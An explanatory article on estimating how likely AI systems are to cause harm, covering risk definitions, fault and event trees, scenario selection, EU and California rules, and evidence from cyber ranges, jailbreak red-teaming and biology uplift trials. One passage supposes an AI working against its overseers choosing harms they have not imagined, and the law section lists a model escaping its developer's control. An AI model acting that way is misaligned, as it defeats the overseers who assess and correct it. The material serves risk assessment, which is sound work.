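# Estimating the Probability That an AI System Causes Harm

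## What an estimate of the probability of harm must state

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimation means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause a particular bad outcome, such as deaths, injuries or financial loss. Developers do this when deciding whether to release a system, and regulators increasingly want to see the result. The harm can come from a person misusing the system, for example to break into a computer network, or from the system itself failing, for example by giving a nurse the wrong dosage for a drug.

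Most of the methods for estimating this probability come from older industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which split a possible reactor disaster into smaller events, put a probability on each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of this approach on a complex engineered system. The approach works well where engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have very general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. An AI estimate therefore relies more on judgement than a reactor estimate does, and its readers need to know exactly what the number refers to.

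### Hazard, harm and risk

A *harm* is a bad outcome in the world. A *hazard* is a property of a system, or of the way people use it, that could lead to a harm. High voltage is a hazard, and so is an AI system's ability to find flaws in other people's software. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety engineers and the European Union's AI Act both define risk this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers this definition to the broader one in the general management standard ISO 31000, where risk means any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

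People often confuse hazard with risk when they discuss AI. A company that reports a system's high score on a test of hacking skill has measured a hazard. The risk that anyone loses money also depends on who gets access to the system, whom they attack and how good the defences are. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves.

### What to fix before giving a number

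An estimate of the probability of harm must state what counts as harm and how large the harm must be. For an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) that pays a company's invoices, the probability of harm over a year of use is probably close to 100% if harm means any wrong payment, but it may be well under 1% if harm means a single loss of more than €1 million.

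The estimate must specify the system just as carefully. The language model inside the agent cannot pay anyone without access to a bank account, and the risk also changes if a person must approve every payment above €10,000. Jackson and colleagues therefore assess whole systems, including their tools and interfaces, whereas many companies test only the model.

An estimate must describe the deployment, meaning who uses the system, how much they use it, and what outside input it receives. An agent that reads invoices from twenty known suppliers faces fewer attempts to trick it than one that reads anything sent to a public address. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered standard public release and have less consistently covered other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes for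 selected users. The estimate must also state the period it covers, since a 2% chance of harm over a year is a very different risk from a 2% chance over the life of a product.

Finally, an estimate must state whether it gives the total risk or the *uplift*, which is the risk that the AI system adds. Suppose the agent makes a ruinous payment once in a million invoices, and the clerks it replaces did so three times in a million. The total risk is one in a million, but the uplift is minus two in a million, so the company is safer with the agent than with the clerks.

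Readers can interpret an uplift figure only if they know its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines that AI developers use, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. For example, if each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though no single increase looks alarming. Safety engineers also distinguish *inherent* risk, before safeguards, from *residual* risk, after them, and an estimate should make clear which it gives.

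An estimate that specifies all of this might read: "With safeguards on, the total probability that this agent, with bank access and human approval required for payments above €10,000, makes at least one wrong payment of more than €1 million at any of our 100 customers during 2027 is 2%."

### From one use to a whole year

Tests usually give a rate per use, while decisions usually concern a year. If the probability of harm in one use is p, the probability that one use passes without harm is 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, the probability that all n of them pass without harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one harm is what remains:

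P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million per invoice, a company that pays 2,000 invoices a year runs a risk of about 0.2% a year. If the agent's developer serves 100 such companies, n is 200,000 and P is about 18%. With 1,000 companies, n is 2 million and P is about 86%. Multiplying p by n in the last case gives 2, which cannot be a probability but is the *expected number* of harms per year. When the product is small, it is close to P. A system's *exposure* is the number of uses, or the time in use, under conditions where the harm could occur. A decision-maker who does not know the exposure can learn little from a rate per use.

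To keep the yearly risk below 1% across 200,000 invoices, the developer needs a failure rate below about one in 20 million invoices. Testing a few thousand invoices cannot demonstrate a rate that low.

The formula can mislead because it assumes that harms are independent. Copies of the same AI model share the same flaws, and a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others, so harms may occur in clusters.

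### Chance and ignorance

Estimates of the probability of harm involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation, which remains even when the rate of harm is known exactly. For example, someone who knows how often a system makes mistakes on invoices still can't predict which invoice it will get wrong. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the rate itself, and more evidence can reduce it.

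Uncertainty about p changes the probability of harm even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose the developer with 2 million invoices a year is unsure of p. It thinks the agent is equally likely to have a hidden flaw, which would make p two in a million, or no flaw, which would make p zero. The average rate is still one in a million, but the probability of at least one ruinous payment in the year is now about 49% instead of 86%, because in half of the possible cases nothing ever goes wrong. Over ten years, the probability is practically 100% with the known rate and 50% with the unknown one. Putting the average rate into the formula would give the higher figure in both cases.

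It would also hide what the developer should do. If the rate is known, only a better safeguard or less use will lower the risk. If the uncertainty is about whether there is a hidden flaw, looking for it before release may be very valuable. For catastrophic AI risks, the uncertainty extends beyond a single unknown rate. Jackson and colleagues note that experts disagree about both how the scenarios would unfold and what values to put into them.

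### Forms of estimate and what they allow

An estimate can take several forms, and they are not equally useful.

| Form | Example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Moderate" | Sort risks for attention, if everyone uses the word alike |
| Score | 7 out of 10 | Rank systems that assessors scored by the same rule |
| Matrix cell | Probability 1–10% a year, damage €10–100 million | Separate rare disasters from frequent nuisances and put rough bounds on the expected loss |
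| Range | 0.1% to 2% a year | Compare the risk with a limit, if the whole range lies on one side of it |
| Distribution | Most likely near 0.5% a year, with a one-in-20 chance of more than 2% | Work out how likely the risk is to exceed a limit, and weigh safeguards against their cost |

Even a matrix cell with numbers on it can be too coarse for a decision. In the example above, the expected loss could be anywhere between €100,000 and €10 million a year, so the cell is not enough to determine whether a safeguard that costs €1 million a year is worth its cost. A range is better, provided its author states how confident they are that it contains the true value.

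Anyone can draw a curve around a guess, so a distribution is not in itself better evidence than a word such as "unlikely". But numbers make it possible to compare and correct estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect quantified estimates to let people compare AI risks with established threats in other fields, find which unknowns matter most and update the result as evidence arrives. They also think that building the model is useful before any numbers go in, because the work exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

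The clearest use of a probability estimate is to compare it with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. This limit specifies the harm, the unit of exposure and the maximum probability. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

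If a limit per hour of use, like the one in aviation, is applied to an AI system with very many users, it can permit a yearly risk that few people would accept. Suppose an AI service has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a fatal disaster, and people use it for 100 million hours a year. The risk per hour of use is about one in 10 billion, a tenth of the aviation limit. But the same estimate, stated per year, is 100 times the level that the UK nuclear industry calls unacceptable.

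Most AI developers have no limit of this kind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability of harm, but they leave out much of what determines the harm, including who the attackers are.

### What the law asks for

In the EU, the most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company that follows the Code gets a "presumption of conformity". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, this means regulators will assume the company complies with the AI Act.

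Measure 3.3 requires companies that sign the Code to model each systemic risk, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and building on specific scenarios. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a distribution or another adequate format, so a rating of "moderate" can be enough. Measure 4.1 requires them to define and justify their criteria for accepting risk, usually as measurable tiers, and to apply those criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for factors such as later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that failed to show its full ability, and people getting around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

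A company must estimate a probability and take its analysis into account when it decides, but Measure 4.1 lets it define the tiers by capability alone, so it never has to state the highest probability it would accept. CSET pointed out that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must choose in advance and so cannot easily loosen the standard just before a release.

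California's law is more exact about the harm and vaguer about the probability. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

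- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers development, storage and internal use as well as release. It specifies no time period and no numerical threshold for "material", so a developer cannot tell whether a chance of one in 10,000 a year counts. It partly specifies a baseline by excluding risk from information that the model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

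Large developers, with revenues above $500 million a year, must publish a framework that describes how they assess these risks, and must publish summaries of the assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Developers decide how to do the assessments.

Neither set of rules determines which method to use. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the "state of the art" in AI risk modelling is. GovAI reports that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

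Both sets of rules are in force. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

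California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. On 18 November 2026, California's governor announced recommendations for state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but that review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

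## Mapping the routes from the system to the harm

The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to base their risk models on specific scenarios, which the companies must find and choose themselves. A *scenario* is one chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios and then estimating how likely and how severe they are. The paper found that most published attempts at estimation for AI measure only what a model can do. Published scenarios tend to cover a single subject, such as cybercrime, and usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm.

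### Working backward from the harm

An analyst builds a *fault tree* by starting with the harm and tracing its causes backward, one step at a time, until reaching events whose probability someone can estimate. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the next one, and an OR gate joins events that can each cause it alone. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of them happens.

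Take the invoice-paying agent again. The harm is at least one wrong payment of more than €1 million at any of the developer's 100 customers in a year. Suppose the analyst finds four basic events, with these invented probabilities for the year:

- a forged invoice of that size fools the agent: 10%
- the agent misreads a genuine invoice and proposes a payment of that size: 5%
- the person who approves large payments passes a wrong one: 10%
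- a software fault releases a wrong payment of that size without asking for approval: 0.5%

The calculation has three steps:

- Forged invoice OR misread invoice: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%
- Either of these AND a mistaken approval: 14.5% × 10% = 1.45%
- That combination OR the software fault: 1 − (0.9855 × 0.995) = 1.9%

The tree also helps the developer choose between safeguards. Halving the approver's error rate would lower the total to 1.2%, whereas removing the software fault altogether would lower it only to 1.45%, even though that fault can cause the harm without any other failure.

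This assumes that the approver's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is doubtful. A forged invoice good enough to fool the agent is probably good enough to fool a tired accountant too. If the approver passes 40% of the forgeries that have fooled the agent, but still only 10% of the misread invoices, the total rises from 1.9% to 5.0%.

Fault trees work best for machines made of parts with known failure rates. An engineer can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the records of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts in this way. In the tree above, the model is therefore a single component, and its failure rate has to come from tests or judgement.

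### Working forward from a first event

An *event tree* runs in the other direction. The analyst starts with a first event and adds a branch wherever things could turn out differently. The probability of each branch depends on the branches before it.

Suppose the first event, a forged invoice fooling the agent, has a 10% probability in the year, and the approver then passes the invoice 40% of the time. If the money goes out, the customer notices within a day in half of cases, and the bank then recovers the money 60% of the time. If the customer notices later, the bank recovers it only 10% of the time.

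| What happens after the forgery fools the agent | Probability in the year |
|---|---|
| The approver rejects the payment | 6.0% |
| Paid, noticed within a day, recovered | 1.2% |
| Paid, noticed within a day, lost | 0.8% |
| Paid, noticed later, recovered | 0.2% |
| Paid, noticed later, lost | 1.8% |

The rows add up to 10%, as they should. The probability of a wrong payment by this route is 4%, but the probability that the customer permanently loses the money is 2.6%. The fault tree ended at the payment, so it could not show this difference or how much quick detection helps. If customers always noticed within a day, the probability of a permanent loss would fall to 1.6%.

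Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. Working forward can reveal harms that nobody was looking for, while working backward from harms that have already happened keeps the analysis realistic. A route that appears in only one of the two analyses points to a gap in the other.

### Scanning a system for scenarios

Analysts who draw trees only for familiar harms will miss unfamiliar ones. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, designed the Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI framework to make the search for harms more systematic. Since no list of harms can be complete, assessors go through four categories of "aspects" and look for the most serious plausible harms connected with each.

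| Category | Examples of aspects | A question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools | Can it work out how to avoid a delay? |
| Domain knowledge | Software engineering, life sciences, social sciences | Does it know enough accounting to make a wrong payment look routine? |
| Affordances | Access to tools, access control, speed and scale | Can it add a new supplier by itself? |
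| Impact domains | Individuals, society, the biosphere | Who suffers if a supplier goes unpaid? |

PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* breaks these categories down into five levels, from broad groups to individual hazards. Impact on individuals, for example, covers the body, the mind, money and opportunities, privacy, and personal autonomy.

Assessors can use several methods to move from an aspect to a scenario. In *bottleneck analysis*, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and look for harms that become possible. They also consider how aspects combine. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together enable a sophisticated attack that would be impossible with only two of them.

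Assessors must look for harms from competence as well as incompetence. Misreading an invoice is incompetence. But an agent told to avoid late fees might discover that invoices marked "urgent" skip the approval step and start marking invoices urgent, which takes competence but isn't what anyone wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability detect incompetence more easily, although they expect competence to cause the larger harms. If this new route has a 1% chance of causing the harm in the year, the total in the fault tree rises from 5.0% to 5.9%.

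For each scenario, assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood over a stated period. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion (10^12). Each of the eight bands above the lowest spans a factor of about 30 on average. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened.

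To arrive at a band, assessors split the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this formula as a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If it can, there is a 10% chance that someone uses the model to attack a hospital during the year, and if someone does, a 4% chance that patients come to harm. The probability of the scenario is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.2%. For an accident, the middle term would be the probability that the system fails in use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors must also allow for dependence between the steps and for the number of opportunities in the period, which can be easy to miss in the short formula.

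A spreadsheet then converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The main report shows the highest level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. Using the highest level instead of an average keeps serious scenarios visible, but it doesn't measure the total risk. If ten independent, equally severe scenarios each have a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%, but the reported level is the same as for one of them. Readers who want a total need a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

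### Choosing a few scenarios from hundreds

A broad scan can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call the choice among them "potentially overwhelming". Their organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, needs a short list of scenarios because it wants precise numbers for each step.

One approach to cybercrime describes each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Attackers fall into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Targets come from official lists of critical sectors, such as healthcare and finance, and types of attack come from a study of real incidents involving AI. These give 560 combinations.

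Murray and colleagues first remove implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those that have been common. They then look for scenarios where AI is likely to matter most, by giving attackers abilities they lacked, letting them attack more often, or making a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices. SaferAI's published cybercrime estimate uses nine scenarios.

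Multiplying up the result for nine scenarios would not give a reliable total for all 560, because SaferAI chose the nine partly because they were common or because AI could assist them. Past frequency is also a weak guide to attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, so Murray and colleagues add some novel ones. The scheme requires an attacker, but for accidents an analyst could similarly combine the type of error, the setting and the people affected. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

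### How finely to divide a scenario

Once they have a scenario, Murray and colleagues divide it into how often someone starts the chain of events, how likely the chain is to succeed, and how much harm follows. For misuse, they also divide the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. AI can affect these separately, by drawing in new attackers and by speeding up existing ones.

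Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 75 and the attempts per group to eight, the expected loss rises to $12 million a year. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would miss this increase, because the rate is still 1%.

The probability of success usually needs the most division. Murray and colleagues keep splitting it until an expert can estimate each step and the steps capture every way in which AI could help. They avoid a split in these cases:

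- The new step is helpful to the attacker but not necessary.
- Its outcome would send the attack down a different path, which calls for a more complicated model.
- It repeats a way of failing that an earlier step already covers.
- Data exist for the outcome of the larger step but not for what happens inside it.

Counting the same cause of failure in two steps can make an estimate far too low. Suppose half of all fraudulent emails fail because they are badly written, and the rest succeed. If the model has one step for writing a convincing email and another for the reader believing it, and each step applies the 50% failure rate for bad writing, the model gives a success rate of 25% instead of 50%.

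Fine-grained models are useful because experts find narrow questions easier to answer than broad ones that require weighing many things at once. These models also show which step holds attackers back, and so where a safeguard would help most. Because most tests of AI measure narrow skills, analysts can match a test to a narrow step more easily than to a whole attack.

The case for coarse models is that they let an expert who estimates the chance of breaking into a network draw on knowledge of all the ways people do it, including ways that a modeller would leave out. Once the modeller fixes the steps, the estimate excludes any other way in. Fine models also take more work, and experts may imagine a different method for each step, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could really happen.

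Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound. An attack with ten steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has an 11% chance of success. If experts estimate each step at 70% instead, the result falls to 3%. The estimate is likely to be too low if the model leaves out the attacker's ability to try another way when a step fails.

A detailed model is better for choosing safeguards, while a coarse estimate is often better for the overall probability when good records exist. Making both is worthwhile because a large gap between them suggests that the detailed model omits a route or counts an obstacle twice.

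### Harms that nobody has listed

A more serious problem is that any total built from scenarios leaves out the routes nobody has listed. Adding the "urgent" invoices raised the estimate from 5.0% to 5.9%, but they were just as dangerous before anyone thought of them. Even if every listed probability is right, the total is only a lower bound, so it can show that a system exceeds a limit but not that the system stays within one. This also makes careful developers look bad, because one that models 30 scenarios will tend to report a higher risk than one that models five, even if their systems are identical.

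*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of the most advanced AI lack not only data but also a full list of the events that need probabilities. Without that list, they cannot calculate how much of the risk they have left out. Drug regulators, by contrast, may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Experience can also mislead AI analysts, because people tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has.

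Coarse estimates avoid part of this objection. A record of all wrong payments above €1 million includes those that went wrong in ways no analyst would have listed. But a harm that has never happened has no such record, so the objection applies in full.

Carpenter and colleagues respond with a method for enlarging the list. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". One group writes a detailed story about an invented catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates its probability and its cost. An agency adds the result to the estimate for observed events, publishes it and commissions another story. Each round moves a catastrophe from the third category to the second.

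In their mathematical model, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and cause an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who does not speculate in this organised way still notices some fraction π of the imagined risk, and so underestimates the expected loss by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If underwriters expect one such catastrophe every 50 years, at a cost of €10 billion, the expected loss is €200 million a year. An analyst who identifies only a quarter of that risk misses €150 million a year.

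The formula measures how far one analyst's estimate falls short of the underwriters' estimate, not how far either is from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, adding more stories will make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues rely on separating the two groups to prevent this, since the people who invent a frightening story have no say in its probability and the underwriters can assign it a probability near zero.

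The detail in the stories causes another difficulty. An exact place and time make the damage easier to calculate, but the chance of that exact event is almost nil, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar events. Carpenter and colleagues recognise the importance of knowing which details matter for this estimate, but they do not settle the question.

Part of the method already exists in American terrorism insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the US Treasury invents an attack each year and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their losses from it. The Treasury has held 11 of these "data calls", and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The essay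 proposes a similar exercise for AI. Many AI catastrophes would cause kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, and terrorism also seemed impossible to insure in the autumn of 2001. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but weak evidence that they can estimate its probability, because the data call covers losses and not the chance of the attack. The growth of terrorism insurance also does not show that insurers can price the most extreme risks, since the government pays most of the losses above a certain threshold. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers do not have enough data on the frequency or size of AI losses to price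 them. It also notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

Nobody knows how much risk remains unimagined, however many stories the narrators invent. *Dark Speculation* does not model this unimagined risk. Its rule for when to stop compares the cost of another round with the expected benefit, but that benefit depends on catastrophes nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues concede that speculation could make analysts overconfident, because people may assume that little is missing after working through a long list. Narrators may also favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters. Finally, the basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although one may set off others.

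An AI system working against its overseers could also learn which harms they have imagined and choose a different one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, though secrecy would make it harder for experts to share scenarios and combine their estimates.

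## Capability and behaviour tests as evidence

An analyst who has divided a scenario into steps needs a probability for each step, and tests of the AI system give evidence for some of these probabilities. *Capability* tests measure what a system can do when testers try to get its best performance. *Propensity* tests measure how often it does something unprompted or in ordinary use. Analysts can rarely use a score from either kind of test directly as a probability. The score is usually a *key risk indicator*, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence for a term in the estimate.

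| Test | Term it informs | Cost | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of questions or tasks | Whether the capability exists | Up to a few million dollars to build, little to rerun | Often within months, once models reach the top scores |
| Realistic task environment, such as a simulated company network | Whether the system can complete a whole chain of steps | Months of specialist work to build, then up to hundreds of dollars per run | With the next generation of models |
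| Expert red-teaming: specialists try to get round the safeguards | Whether the safeguards fail against a skilled person | Hours or more of specialists' time | When the model or its safeguards change |
| Randomised uplift trial: people attempt a task with or without AI | How much the system raises a person's chance of success | About $2 million and a year's work for a large one | Sometimes before publication |
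| Propensity test: the system gets a chance to misbehave | How often the system starts the harmful act itself | Cheap to run, hard to make realistic | With each new model or new kind of use |

### Capability as a condition for harm

In the hospital example above, the assessor gave the model a 50% chance of being able to find serious flaws in hospital software, and estimated the probability of the whole scenario at 0.2%. If a test proves that the model has this capability, the 50% becomes 100%, but the scenario's probability rises only to 0.4%. If a test proves that the model lacks it, the probability falls to zero. A capability test can therefore rule out a misuse scenario, but it cannot by itself show that the scenario is likely.

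According to the evaluation group METR (2026), AI developers used to cite benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts as evidence against biological risks. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Once a model passes a benchmark, the result is no longer evidence against the risk, so the analyst has to estimate the other terms in the probability estimate.

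Low capability can also cause harm, because many accidents require only that people trust a system with work it does badly. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent switches to a cheaper model, and the yearly chance that the agent misreads an invoice and proposes a ruinous payment rises from 5% to 50%. With everything else unchanged, the total in the fault tree rises from 5.0% to 9.3%. Yet the cheaper model would probably look safer on a test of hacking skill, which is the kind of harmful ability that misuse usually requires.

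### An attack on a simulated company

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that people or AI models try to break into. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes the hardest range it has used so far. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it did not contain a deliberate weakness for models to find. The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

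*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions favoured the attacker, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

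- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection software, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

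The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software. It is hard to know which way this affects the result, because old software and careless users give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked.

Even allowing for sampling error in 12 runs, the result supports a high probability of success when an attacker has a model without safeguards and nobody is watching the network. It gives little information about whether a security team would notice an intruder within 15 hours, and detection may matter most at a well-defended company. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result is not an estimate of uplift.

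The cost of a run is evidence for a different term, the number of attempts. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 23 median runs with GPT-6 Astra and about 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Cheaper runs could let anyone who gets past the safeguards attempt more attacks, even if the success rate stays the same.

The range also became outdated quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and both Astra models completed it the first time AISI tested them.

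Because AISI switched the safeguards off, an estimate for public use needs a separate term for the chance that an attacker gets round them. Expert red-teaming provides evidence about that chance. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The specialists still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards that take an expert a few hours to get round may stop a hobbyist but will hardly delay a state. A time is therefore more useful to an analyst than a pass or fail, because the analyst can compare it with the skill and patience of the attackers in the scenario.

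### Trials with people

Uplift trials measure what people achieve with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest. The organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

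In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect, so the result does not justify entering "no uplift" in an estimate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

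Other results suggest that AI helped a little. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate, with its full range, is better evidence for a laboratory step in a risk model than the absence of a significant difference. But it is for novices in a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

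Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this trial with the laboratory trial. The difference between their results suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Using 4.16 for a laboratory step would give an effect about three times as large as Hong and colleagues estimated.

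Uplift on a task also does not necessarily raise the risk of harm in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model. This makes sense if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, but not for a model that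 anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

There is already evidence that the trial's result is out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates the uplift that current models would provide, though measuring by how much would require another trial.

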